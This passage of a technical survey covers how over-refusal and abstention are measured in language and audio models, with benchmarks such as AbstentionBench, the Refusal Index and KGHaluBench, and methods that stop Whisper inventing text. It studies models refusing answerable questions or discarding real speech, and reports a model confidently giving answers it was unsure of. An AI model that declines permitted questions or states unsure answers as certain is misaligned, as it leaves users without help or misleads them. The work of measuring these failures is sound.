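When testers force a model to answer the questions it declined, it will get some right by luck. On a test with four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, so counting these answers makes over-refusal look worse than it is. Some models trained to decline also keep declining when told to answer, and the tester then has to rely on the answers the model gave before that training.

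Comparing the trained model with the original also shows how many right answers the model lost in training. If the original gets 580 of the 800 answerable questions right when it has to answer them all, and the trained model gets 540, the model has lost 40 right answers in addition to the 60 that it now declines.

The test on a new subject is important because a model can learn to decline whatever looks unfamiliar. R-Tuning, for example, led one model to decline most school maths problems. The test also needs enough questions to measure over-refusal precisely. A rate of 11% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 540 questions and about 8 points with 54.

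### Coverage curves

A single run gives one value for coverage and one for selective accuracy. To draw a curve, a tester can rank the answers by a confidence score and move the cut-off, or repeat the test while prompting the model to be more or less cautious. Suppose the invented model is also made to answer all 1,000 questions and gives a confidence score with each answer.

| Answers kept, most confident first | Right | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
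|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 20% | 95% |
| 400 | 360 | 40% | 90% |
| 600 | 480 | 60% | 80% |
| 800 | 530 | 80% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 540 | 100% | 54% |

Selective accuracy would stay at 54% at every coverage if the confidence scores were useless, and at 100% up to a coverage of 54% if they were perfect. The curve also shows that dropping the least confident answers works better than relying on this model's own refusals. Keeping the 600 most confident answers gives 480 right and 120 wrong, while the model's refusals left 480 right and 170 wrong.

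### The Refusal Index

Telling a model to be more cautious raises its refusal rate, but doesn't necessarily make it better at choosing what to decline. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Refusal Index to measure how well a model chooses, separately from how often it declines. The index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. A value of 1 means the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means it has no such tendency.

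Nobody can read these probabilities off a single response, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from the two-pass test. They assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to decline and one for the tendency to be wrong, and that the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model declines when the first score passes a threshold and is wrong when the second does. The observed rates fix the thresholds, and the number of questions that pass both determines ρ. The index is then

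(6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

In the worked example, the model declined 25% of the 800 answerable questions and would have got 32.5% wrong. If declining and being wrong were unrelated, 8.1% of the questions would be in both groups, but the table has 140 (17.5%). That overlap corresponds to a ρ of about 0.69 and an index of 0.67.

Pan and colleagues ran five models on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged different amounts of refusal. The standard deviation across prompts, divided by the mean, was 0.39 for the refusal rate, 0.22 for an F-score that combines accuracy with selective accuracy, and 0.09 for the Refusal Index. The index therefore corrects for how cautious the prompt makes a model, though it varied more for Gemma 3 12B (0.23). Across models, the index had an 85% correlation with a measure that takes much more computation because it samples each question 100 times.

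The Refusal Index is less convincing as a way to rank models. Pan and colleagues compared rankings across eight test settings, using a statistic that is 1 when all the rankings agree and about 0.25 when they are random. The F-score got 0.90 and the index got 0.47. After they removed the influence of accuracy and refusal rate, the F-score fell to 0.39 while the index stayed at 0.49. The index therefore measures something separate from accuracy and refusal rate, but its rankings still vary considerably across settings.

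Among the 16 models tested, accuracy explained less than a quarter of the variation in the index, and size was not strongly related to it. The model's family was the best predictor, and two Claude models scored highest. Five open models averaged 0.48 when they answered from memory, but only 0.32 on a test that included documents without the answer and 0.24 on one that included contradictory documents.

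A high index doesn't mean that a model declines often enough. A model could decline only the few questions it is most likely to fail, score well on the index and still get hundreds of others wrong. If a model never declines, the index can't be estimated.

### Which measure shows which failure

| Failure | Measures that show it | Measures that can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket refusal | Coverage, over-refusal rate | Selective accuracy, share of unanswerable questions declined |
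| Refusal by topic or phrasing | Over-refusal for each topic, matched pairs, reworded questions | Any average over the whole test |
| Confident errors | Selective accuracy at low coverage | Accuracy, refusal rate |
| Loss of accuracy | Forced answers before and after training | Selective accuracy, Refusal Index |

A model that declines every medical question and answers everything else can have the same overall refusal rate as one that judges each question separately. Breaking the results down by topic distinguishes the two models. Asking the same question in several wordings shows whether a model is reacting to a particular phrase.

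### Judging refusals written in free text

All these counts depend on recognising a refusal. A program that searches for "I don't know" will miss "My sources don't cover that" and wrongly catch "I don't know of a better candidate than McClintock". Most testers therefore use another language model to identify refusals, but they first have to define a refusal.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention broadly enough to include caveats and partial answers, so a judge could count "I'm not certain, but I think it was Joshua Lederberg" as an abstention even though the name is wrong. A user who wanted a name would probably come away with the wrong one. Giving hedged answers their own label avoids this problem.

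Some models respond by denying that the thing in the question exists or happened. *DeclineCraft* (October 2026), a test that includes questions about web pages published after a cut-off date, treats this as a way of declining. When models had no retrieved documents, such denials made up 32.4% of responses to the test's unanswerable questions, and in 9 of 14 model families they were more common than admissions of ignorance. A denial is the right response to a false premise, but if a user asks about a real event from last month, "that never happened" is a confident error. A test that counts this error as a refusal will make the model look more careful than it is.

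The label "unanswerable" can be wrong too. GPT-OSS 120B's published knowledge cut-off came before all of those later pages, yet without retrieval it scored 19.8% accuracy on the questions based on them. It must have guessed the correct answers or inferred them from older knowledge.

The judge also makes mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which was 88% accurate on a sample labelled by hand. If its errors were equally common in both directions, a model that never declined would appear to decline 12% of the time, and one that declined 60% of the time would appear to decline 57.6%. The measured difference between them would be about 46 points instead of 60. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this. In this example, the tester would subtract 0.12 from the observed rate and divide by 0.76. But the error rates may differ between models, so it is best to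 check some responses from each by hand.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

AbstentionBench, which appeared in June 2025, was the first large test of how well models decline across many kinds of question. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which cover six situations: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the information may be out of date, the matter is subjective, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

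Kirichenko and colleagues paired maths and science problems with copies in which they had deleted everything before the final question. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A model that refused every question would have perfect recall, but they also measured the share of abstentions that were justified, which was generally high.

The study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size hardly mattered, as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well on average as the version with 8 billion.

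Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, with the ordinary models they were trained from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even on maths and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. For one of the two, s1.1, they also varied the length of the reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning gave more right answers, but abstention either stayed the same or fell. The results for o1 were mixed.

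The models often mentioned the missing information in their reasoning but then invented it in the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is the reward, which favours definite answers. In support of this, they found that Tülu 3, an open model, abstained less after the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Their explanation also fits the later finding that GRPO with a two-valued reward almost eliminates abstention. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

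#### What later tests found

Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but fail to indicate this in their answers. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026) tested seven reasoning models on answerable and unanswerable questions. The models tended to do worse on the unanswerable questions, and generated at least as much reasoning for them.

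*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) used 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction to test models that control robots. When the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, six leading models abstained 41.3% of the time on average. When the instruction could refer to more than one object, they abstained only 2.6% of the time. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model, lowered its abstention rate.

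These studies mainly test whether a model detects missing information, so a developer testing the knowledge boundary also needs ordinary factual recall questions.

### Two models with the same number of good answers

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, tested recall with questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each asks for an overview of a person, business, painting or other subject, including three particular facts. An automatic filter compares the response with a description of the subject and labels it "aligned", "hallucinated" or "abstained". Two small models produced the same share of aligned responses:

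| Model | Aligned | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |

Robertson and colleagues conclude that the two models know the same amount and that Llama hallucinates less because it declines more. Llama might know more, since it may have declined subjects it could have described, but only a second pass would show this. For a user, Llama is still clearly better, because it gives as many aligned responses and about half as many hallucinated ones. However, "aligned" is a loose standard, since both models got more than half of the specific facts wrong in their aligned responses. The filter also agreed with human judges only 79.2% of the time.

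The benchmark's overall score gives one point for each of the three facts and one point for abstaining. Llama scored 28.9 and Gemma 19.5, and the published rates imply that the points for abstaining account for the whole difference. They also imply that a model that declined every question would score about 33, which is higher than the scores of six of the 25 models tested.

Two OpenAI models scored almost the same, 49.6 for GPT-5 mini and 48.1 for GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-5 mini declined 49.7% of the questions and GPT-4.1 mini only 0.4%. According to the published rates, about 46% of GPT-5 mini's responses were aligned and 4% were hallucinated, against 78% and 22% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini is therefore the better choice unless a hallucinated response does at least 1.8 times as much harm as an aligned one does good. The test doesn't show whether GPT-5 mini knows much less or declines many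 subjects it knows.

### Leading models in autumn 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision of its factual recall test, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalize declining. This is the score at λ = 1. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), leads with 67. Its accuracy is 79%, so about 12% of its responses must have been wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%.

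In an earlier edition of the table, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67%, which implies that it got 24% wrong and declined or partly answered 9%. Fable 5.2 therefore gave half as many wrong answers without declining more questions overall. Easier questions can't explain this improvement, because the revision removed questions that had become too easy. More reasoning also doesn't seem to lower scores on this test, since Fable 5.2 scored 64 at its "high" setting and 67 at its maximum.

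Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not right. By the figures above, it is about 57% for Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Which of the two models is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If Gemini answered 60% of the questions correctly, for example, it would get only 1.6% wrong, and would beat Fable 5.2 whenever the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about 1.8 times the credit for a right one.

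A low hallucination rate means little without the model's accuracy. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in the earlier table, at 1%. With only about a billion parameters, it can answer few of the questions correctly, so it presumably declined almost all of them.

#### What the developers report

A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error. It measures how often the model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The card reports that Astra does both substantially less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its section on hallucinations gives no abstention rate. A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer, so these measures don't show whether Astra knows more or is more cautious, and they can't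 detect over-refusal.

Anthropic counts right, wrong and uncertain answers separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the company's April 2026 system card, gives results for Claude Mythos Preview on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions. The model got 60.1% right and was uncertain about 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 33.1.

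In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on factual questions than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The extra answers were therefore wrong at least as often as they were right, which makes Mythos 5.1 a worse choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Counting refusals would miss this failure, but a tester can look for it by asking the same question several times or by comparing the model's reasoning with its final answer.

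## Declining a whole recording in speech recognition

A language model that can't answer a question usually lacks a fact, but a speech recogniser may lack sound that training can't restore. The right way to decline depends on what the system is for. A recogniser should write nothing when the recording is silent. A voice assistant should ask the user to repeat a garbled request, and a model that answers questions about recordings should reply "I don't know" if the recording doesn't contain the answer.

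Failing to decline a recording can cause harm. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Koenecke's group in which about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Of those inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for people with speech impairments such as aphasia, especially when the recordings contained long pauses.

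### Why Whisper writes text when nobody speaks

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio without checking the transcripts by hand. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, explain that this data may pair silence, noise or music with arbitrary text, which teaches the model to produce fluent sentences for such audio. Wang and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, which contains 8,732 short clips of city sounds, and it produced text for 99.97% of them. The output was "so" for 55.2% of the clips and longer than five tokens for only 8.5%.

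Whisper has two special tokens that could prevent this. One is the end-of-transcript token, which leaves the transcript empty if the decoder scores it above every word at the first step. Whisper's default settings forbid the token at that step, but Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Null Token Knows* that removing the ban makes no difference to the standard model. On most recordings without speech, some word still scores higher.

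Whisper also has a no-speech token, which never appears in the transcript. Before writing any words, the decoder gives this token a probability, in competition with the tokens that identify the language. Whisper's software then discards a segment if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the written tokens is below −1. A confident hallucination fails the second condition, so it stays in the transcript however high the no-speech probability is. Aparin and colleagues found that 72.6% of 26,963 non-speech clips got past this filter with Whisper small, and 86.9% with large-v3. According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a program that companies use to run models, offers neither threshold.

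### Making the end of the transcript more likely

Borodin and colleagues found that the end-of-transcript token scores higher on clips without speech than on clips with speech, but another token usually still scores higher. They tried raising its score in Whisper small, using 630 clips without speech and 430 with speech.

The simplest method adds a fixed bias of 5 to the token's score, which multiplies its odds relative to any word by e⁵, or about 148. A more flexible method trains the 768 weights that compute the score. Half the training data is noise and silence with empty transcripts, and the other half is clean speech with correct transcripts. The table compares both methods with others that decide separately whether to keep a recording.

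| Method | Non-speech clips with text | Speech clips emptied or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Whisper small | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| Fixed bias | 24.3% | 7.4% |
| Trained end-of-transcript token | 0.2% | 67.7% |
| No-speech probability, new cut-off | 4.3% | at most 10% |
| FireRedVAD, a separate speech detector | 1.3% | at most 10% |
| Classifier on the decoder's internal states | 0.0% | at most 10% |

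The trained token almost eliminates invented text but also makes the model discard two thirds of the real speech. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this, because the word error rate on held-out clean speech stayed at 5.11%. Only 60 of the 430 speech clips in the table were clean. The rest were sped up or slowed down, had background noise, or contained several people talking at once. The training data had no speech of that kind, so the model probably learned to stop whenever the audio didn't sound like clean speech.

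The no-speech probability does well here, which suggests that Whisper's default filter fails because of how it uses that probability. The classifier is a probe like those that predict whether a language model knows an answer, and it has the best figures in the table. But all the speech clips came from one collection and the non-speech clips from others, so the probe may have partly learned to tell the collections apart. Borodin and colleagues also chose the cut-offs using the same clips on which they report results.

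Speech detectors vary in quality too. Wang and colleagues report that another detector, Silero VAD v5, correctly classified only 61% of the clips in a set of environmental sounds, so much of the noise would still reach the recogniser.

#### A test on new recordings

Borodin and colleagues then fixed their settings and ran some of the methods once on 600 new clips, half with speech and half without.

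| Method | Invented words per minute of non-speech | Deleted words per minute of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Whisper small | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Fixed bias | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| Trained end-of-transcript token | 4.3 | 33.0 |

If a user's audio is half speech, the fixed bias does less harm than the standard model as long as a deleted word is less than 1.4 times as bad as an invented one. But most recordings that people want transcribed are mainly speech. With nine minutes of speech for every minute without it, the bias does less harm only if a deleted word is less than about 0.16 times as bad as an invented one.

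The errors also affect some speakers more than others. With the trained token, the model returned empty transcripts for 8.0% of clean speech clips, compared with 42.7% of noisy clips and 38.7% of clips with accented speech. An average over all speakers would hide these differences in over-refusal.

A third method adds a direction found by a classifier to the weights of the end-of-transcript token. It removed all invented text on the original clips, but on the new ones it produced 35.4 invented words per minute, slightly more than standard Whisper. Borodin and colleagues did not run the speech detector or the internal-state classifier on the new clips, so the methods that did best in the original comparison have yet to be tested on them.

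Results also depend on the recogniser. For Canary-1B, an Nvidia model, a fixed bias reduced the share of non-speech clips that produced text from 79.3% to zero without raising the word error rate. For OWSM v3.1, it reduced the share from 90.7% to 1.3%, but the word error rate rose from 8.2% to 20.9%. Some recognisers with a different design rarely produce text for non-speech. One of them, Conformer-RNN-T, did so for only 1.9% of the original non-speech clips and made fewer errors than Whisper small on clean English. A developer who needs only English may do better with one of these models, but Whisper covers 99 languages.

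### Retraining or steering Whisper

Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of Whisper large-v3 that produce the invented text. Each layer of its decoder has 20 attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. They switched off the head with the same number in every layer, one number at a time, and counted the clips for which the model still produced text. Switching off the three worst heads together lowered the share of such clips in UrbanSound8K from 99.97% to 24.10%, but it raised the word error rate on LibriSpeech's clean audiobook recordings from 2.12% to 3.57%.

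They then restored the three heads and trained only those on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. The resulting model, Calm-Whisper, wrote text for 15.51% of the clips, and its word error rate on real speech was 2.19%. When they trained the whole decoder on the same data instead, the model wrote text for almost none of the clips, but its word error rate on real speech reached 100%.

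Calm-Whisper's small loss of accuracy is encouraging, but the researchers measured it only on audiobooks. The trained end-of-transcript token also did well on clean audiobooks, but it discarded most of the difficult speech. Calm-Whisper therefore needs to be tested on noisy and accented recordings too.

#### Steering the encoder

Aparin and colleagues leave Whisper's weights alone and change its activations while it runs. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and can convert the list back. A classifier identifies the features that best predict whether a non-speech clip will get past Whisper's filter. The system then shifts those features before the decoder receives them:

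*z*′ = *z* + α *s* *z̄*.

Here *z* is a feature's value, *z̄* is its average, *s* is +1 or −1 depending on which direction reduces hallucination, and α sets the strength. For large-v3, shifting ten features in the last encoder layer by five times their average lowered the hallucination rate on the full test set from 86.9% to 29.0%. The word error rate on clean audiobooks rose from 2.11% to 2.38%. Steering two layers lowered the hallucination rate slightly more, to 27.3%, but raised the word error rate to 3.70%, so one layer looks like the better choice.

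The method makes Chinese transcription much less accurate. On AISHELL-1, a set of Mandarin recordings, one-layer steering raised the character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of words, from 10.5% to 39.3%. Aparin and colleagues think this is partly because the autoencoder had no Chinese speech in its training data. Even without steering, passing the activations through the autoencoder increased the errors.

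#### Training on the same phrases as real speech

Whisper repeatedly outputs certain phrases that no one said, such as "thank you for watching". Training it to output nothing for noise can therefore teach it to omit these phrases even when someone does say them. To address this, Zolkepli collected 40,891 such phrases in 100 languages and synthesized recordings of the more common ones. The training data paired noise with empty transcripts and the synthetic recordings with transcripts of the phrases spoken in them.

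Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of large-v3 models with the same settings, giving the synthetic speech to only one model in each pair. Adding it reduced invented words on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs and helped the model recover spoken phrases in 32. The next table compares the pair that includes Zolkepli's preferred model with the original. Zolkepli collected the recordings without speech because they had made a model fail, so the original invents words on them far more often than it would on typical audio.

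| Large-v3 | Voice-free recordings with words | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, audiobooks | Character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Noise training, no synthetic speech | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Noise training and synthetic speech | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

Of the two models, the one without synthetic speech writes words less often, but it misses almost half of the spoken phrases and does very badly across languages. The model with synthetic speech still writes words for nearly half of the voice-free recordings, though for only one of the 42 clips of room tone.

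The comparison doesn't show whether the chosen phrases matter or whether any extra speech would have helped, because leaving out the synthetic speech also raised the share of training clips with empty transcripts from 47% to 77%. Zolkepli considers this change in balance to be how the method works. A third group of models, trained on the same number of ordinary speech clips, would show how much the phrases contribute. The phrase test also uses synthetic speech, so the gain on real voices may be smaller.

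#### Choosing between the methods

On UrbanSound8K, Calm-Whisper does better than one-layer steering, producing text for 15.5% of clips compared with 30.7%. It also has a lower word error rate on audiobooks. The true gap on UrbanSound8K is probably larger, because Wang and colleagues count any text Calm-Whisper produces, while Aparin and colleagues, who tested steering, count only text that gets past Whisper's filter. Zolkepli's rates come from harder recordings, so they can't be compared with either.

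The studies also change different parts of the model. Calm-Whisper changes attention heads, while Zolkepli found that training the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers reduced invented words in all 15 matched comparisons with synthetic speech. Borodin and colleagues could suppress invented text even when they trained randomly selected weights. A developer should therefore choose a method by how much speech it loses on recordings like the users' own. On the present evidence, a speech detector is a sensible first choice, since a developer can adjust or remove it without changing how Whisper transcribes speech. Borodin and colleagues also found that using a detector to cut long recordings into speech segments worked better than changing the end-of-transcript token.

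### Asking the user to repeat a request

An audio language model combines an audio encoder with a language model, so a user can speak to it instead of typing. If noise obscures the request, the model may respond to a request the user never made. For example, it may set a fifty-minute timer when someone in a noisy kitchen asks for a fifteen-minute one. Prompting the user to repeat the request would have been better.

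One could ask the model whether it can make out the recording. Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) tried this with Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*. They added noise to speech, measured the errors in the model's transcripts, and separately asked it whether its transcript would be completely correct. The model often answered yes even when its transcript had many errors. Giving it one example each of a reliable and an unreliable recording helped only a little.

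Javadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, then trained a small predictor on the output of the model's audio encoder. They made the training labels as follows:

1. Mix a speech recording with a particular noise, and have the model transcribe it at different noise levels.
2. Search for the levels at which its word error rate crosses 0%, 10% and 30%.
3. Use those levels to sort recordings into four classes: reliable, minor, moderate and severe degradation.

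As with the knowledge boundary, the labels depend on the model. They also depend on the words and the type of noise, since the noise level at which errors began varied widely between recordings. Using a fixed limit on noise would therefore mislabel many recordings.

The predictor takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors over time and passes it to a small network that outputs one of the four classes. The table shows its F1 score averaged over the classes. "New sources" means that the speech, noise and room acoustics all came from collections not used in training.

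| Audio language model | Familiar sources: predictor | Best alternative | New sources: predictor | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.1 | 70.8 | 78.1 | 66.2 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 87.0 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 79.8 |
| MOSS-Audio | 83.0 | 74.8 | 81.6 | 76.8 |

The predictor's lead is large for Qwen2-Audio but only 4 to 5 points for Phi-4. For Phi-4 and MOSS-Audio, the best alternative was always a score based on the model's own token probabilities, which needs no extra training. But the predictor works before the language model generates any text, so a system can ask the user to repeat the request without first producing a transcript or an answer.

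The predictor rarely flags good audio by mistake. With Qwen2-Audio, it recognised 99.5% of the recordings that the model could transcribe perfectly. But the task is somewhat easier than real use, because Javadi and colleagues left out recordings that the model transcribed badly even without noise, and noise levels close to the boundaries between classes. The predictor has therefore learned to detect noise and echo, and may miss a clearly spoken drug name that the model doesn't know.

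Building the labels takes many transcriptions, but a developer can partly reuse labels made for another model. Training MOSS-Audio's predictor on labels from the other two models lowered its accuracy by 9.7 and 12.9 points. Shifting the noise boundaries, using measurements from 5% of the recordings, reduced these losses to 1.7 and 2.1 points.

#### When a repeat is worthwhile

Javadi and colleagues propose using the predictor to trigger a request to repeat, but they did not test this in conversations. A developer would have to decide which classes should trigger the request, and word error rate is an imperfect guide. In "Please set a timer for fifteen minutes and remind me about the oven", replacing "fifteen" with "fifty" changes one word in 13. The word error rate is only 7.7%, which counts as minor degradation, but the timer would be set for 50 minutes instead of 15.

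Asking again resembles calling a tool, as it costs something and may lead to a right answer. Suppose a right response earns 1 and a wrong one loses λ, as before. If a repeat costs the user α and then succeeds with probability *a*, the system should go ahead without one when its chance *q* of being right satisfies

*q* > *a* − α/(1 + λ).

With *a* = 95% and α = 0.2, the threshold is 85% at λ = 1 and 90% at λ = 3. If the kitchen is still as noisy, a repeat is no more likely to succeed than the original request, so *a* equals *q* and asking again isn't worthwhile. The system would do better to ask the user to move closer or type the request.

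### Teaching audio models to say "I don't know"

A model may be unable to answer a question about a recording even when the recording is clear. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model*, trained Qwen2-Audio to decline such questions, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. They asked the model each question five times. If all five answers were right, they kept the correct answer in the training data. Otherwise, they replaced it with "I don't know". This rule marked 63.5% of the questions as unknown. Requiring only one right answer in five would still have marked 50.2%, so Qwen2-Audio was right all five times or wrong all five times on most questions.

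They trained the model on one kind of audio and tested it on the other two to see whether the skill transfers. The table shows the average score per 100 questions over all six combinations of training and test audio, at two penalties for a wrong answer. It also includes two methods without training. One offers "I don't know" as an option in the prompt, and the other has the model identify the kind of audio and describe or transcribe it before choosing an answer.

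| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0.0% | 11.2 | −77.6 |
| "I don't know" option | 52.1% | 32.9% | 15.0% | 19.2 | −46.6 |
| Describe the audio first | 52.7% | 32.0% | 15.3% | 20.7 | −43.3 |
| Fine-tuned on another kind of audio | 53.7% | 31.9% | 14.4% | 21.8 | −42.1 |

Fine-tuning did best at both penalties, but only slightly better than having the model describe the audio first. At λ = 3, all four methods did worse than declining every question would have.

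In net terms, only about 14% of the refusals replaced right answers, compared with 56% if the model had declined at random. After training on speech alone, for example, the model declined 12.3% of the questions about other sounds, while its accuracy on them fell only from 61.0% to 60.7%. Ma and colleagues conclude that knowing when to decline is a "meta ability" that carries over between kinds of audio. The evidence supports some transfer, but the model declined 35% to 57% of questions about the kind of audio in its training data and only 8% to 26% of questions about other kinds.

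The effect of prompting is less predictable across models. With the "I don't know" option, the older model SALMONN declined 70.2% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 43.6% to 18.3%. The same prompt had almost no effect on Qwen-Audio-Chat, the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio.

Ma and colleagues also criticise the reliability score from RLKF because it can reward random refusal. If a model gets half of its answers right and then declines a fifth of all questions at random, its score rises from 50 to 56. Their alternative, the Reliability Gain Index, compares the model before and after training. It divides the share of the original wrong answers that the model no longer gives by the same share for right answers, then takes the logarithm. Random refusal gives an index of zero. The index was positive in all six transfer tests but, like the Refusal Index, it doesn't show how often a model declines.

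### Testing audio models with questions they should decline

Kuan and Lee (2026), in *AQUA-Bench*, turn ordinary multiple-choice questions about audio into three kinds that have no valid answer:

- **Missing answer.** A dog barks, and the options are a cat, a bird, a lion and a frog.
- **Mismatched options.** A violin plays, and the options for the instrument are "happy", "sad", "surprised" and "angry".
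- **Unsuitable question.** A dog barks, and the question asks what colour it is.

Each question also has an option such as "None of the above". The benchmark counts an unanswerable question only if the model answered the original version correctly, so that poor recognition of sounds isn't mistaken for a failure to decline. The table shows results for animal sounds.

| Model | Original question | Missing answer | Mismatched options | Unsuitable question |
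|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4% | 20.5% | 83.6% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, step by step | | 59.1% | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, step by step | | 31.9% | 35.8% | 35.1% |
| BALSa-MA | 96.4% | 74.9% | 90.2% | 79.5% |
| BALSa-MA, step by step | | 96.9% | 97.8% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 55.3% | 82.0% | 64.6% |

Most models are worst at detecting that the correct answer is missing from the options. Qwen2.5-Omni can identify a dog's bark, but if "dog" isn't an option, it usually picks another animal. Options that don't fit the question are easier to detect, presumably because the mismatch is clear from the text alone. BALSa-MA, which Kuan and Lee developed themselves, does best overall on animal sounds.

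Step-by-step prompting helped in every case in the table, which seems to contradict AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning models abstain less. The instructions probably explain the difference. Kuan and Lee told the models to first consider whether the question was answerable. They also found that even a short hint to choose "None of the above" when no option fits improved all models. The published scores don't show whether these prompts also make models reject correct options more often, so a developer would need to rerun the original questions with the same prompts.

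Users rarely give a model a list of options. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 clips of speech, music and other sounds. Half test claims about the recording itself, such as a question about how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. The other half ask for related facts, such as who recorded the sound of breaking glass and with which microphone. A model can pass by correcting a false assumption or by saying that it can't tell.

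Another language model checks every claim in the response against a description of the clip and, for factual questions, can search the web. It counts the whole response as a hallucination if any detail is unsupported, even if the main answer is right. Soi and colleagues wrote this judge's rules using 1,000 responses labelled by people.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, hallucinated in 36.5% of its responses. The questions are designed to mislead, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use. It also doesn't measure over-refusal, although some of the questions have a clear answer. For example, one question wrongly states that a speaker never mentions William, and a useful model would point out that the speaker does.

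Soi and colleagues also tested four ways of reducing hallucination without retraining. One of them, Audio-Aware Decoding, scores each possible next token once with the recording and once without it, then subtracts a multiple of the second score from the first. This favours words the recording supports over words the model would have written anyway. Some of the methods reduced hallucination, but none eliminated it.

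## Marking the uncertain words in a transcript

A recogniser often gets only a few words in a recording wrong, so rejecting the whole recording would discard many correct words. It can instead decline only the uncertain words, much as explicit knowledge boundary modelling labels single slots in a form "unsure". The system might highlight those words for a reader, replace them with a placeholder, or ask the speaker to repeat them. All of these depend on estimating how likely each word is to be right.

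### Confidence scores for single words

Whisper calculates a probability for every token it writes, and many words consist of several tokens. In *Pisets*, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) turned these probabilities into word scores for a Russian transcription system. Scoring a word by its least probable token, or by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, worked better than averaging them.

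Bondarenko and colleagues tested the scores on seven lecture recordings of 20 to 40 minutes. Marking about 5% of the words as uncertain caught 35% of the wrong words, seven times as many as marking the same number at random would. WER was about 9% on these recordings, so by a rough calculation at most two thirds of the marked words were wrong. They also tried marking words on which two recognisers disagreed, or which changed when they slowed the audio down. Neither method reliably beat the token probabilities.

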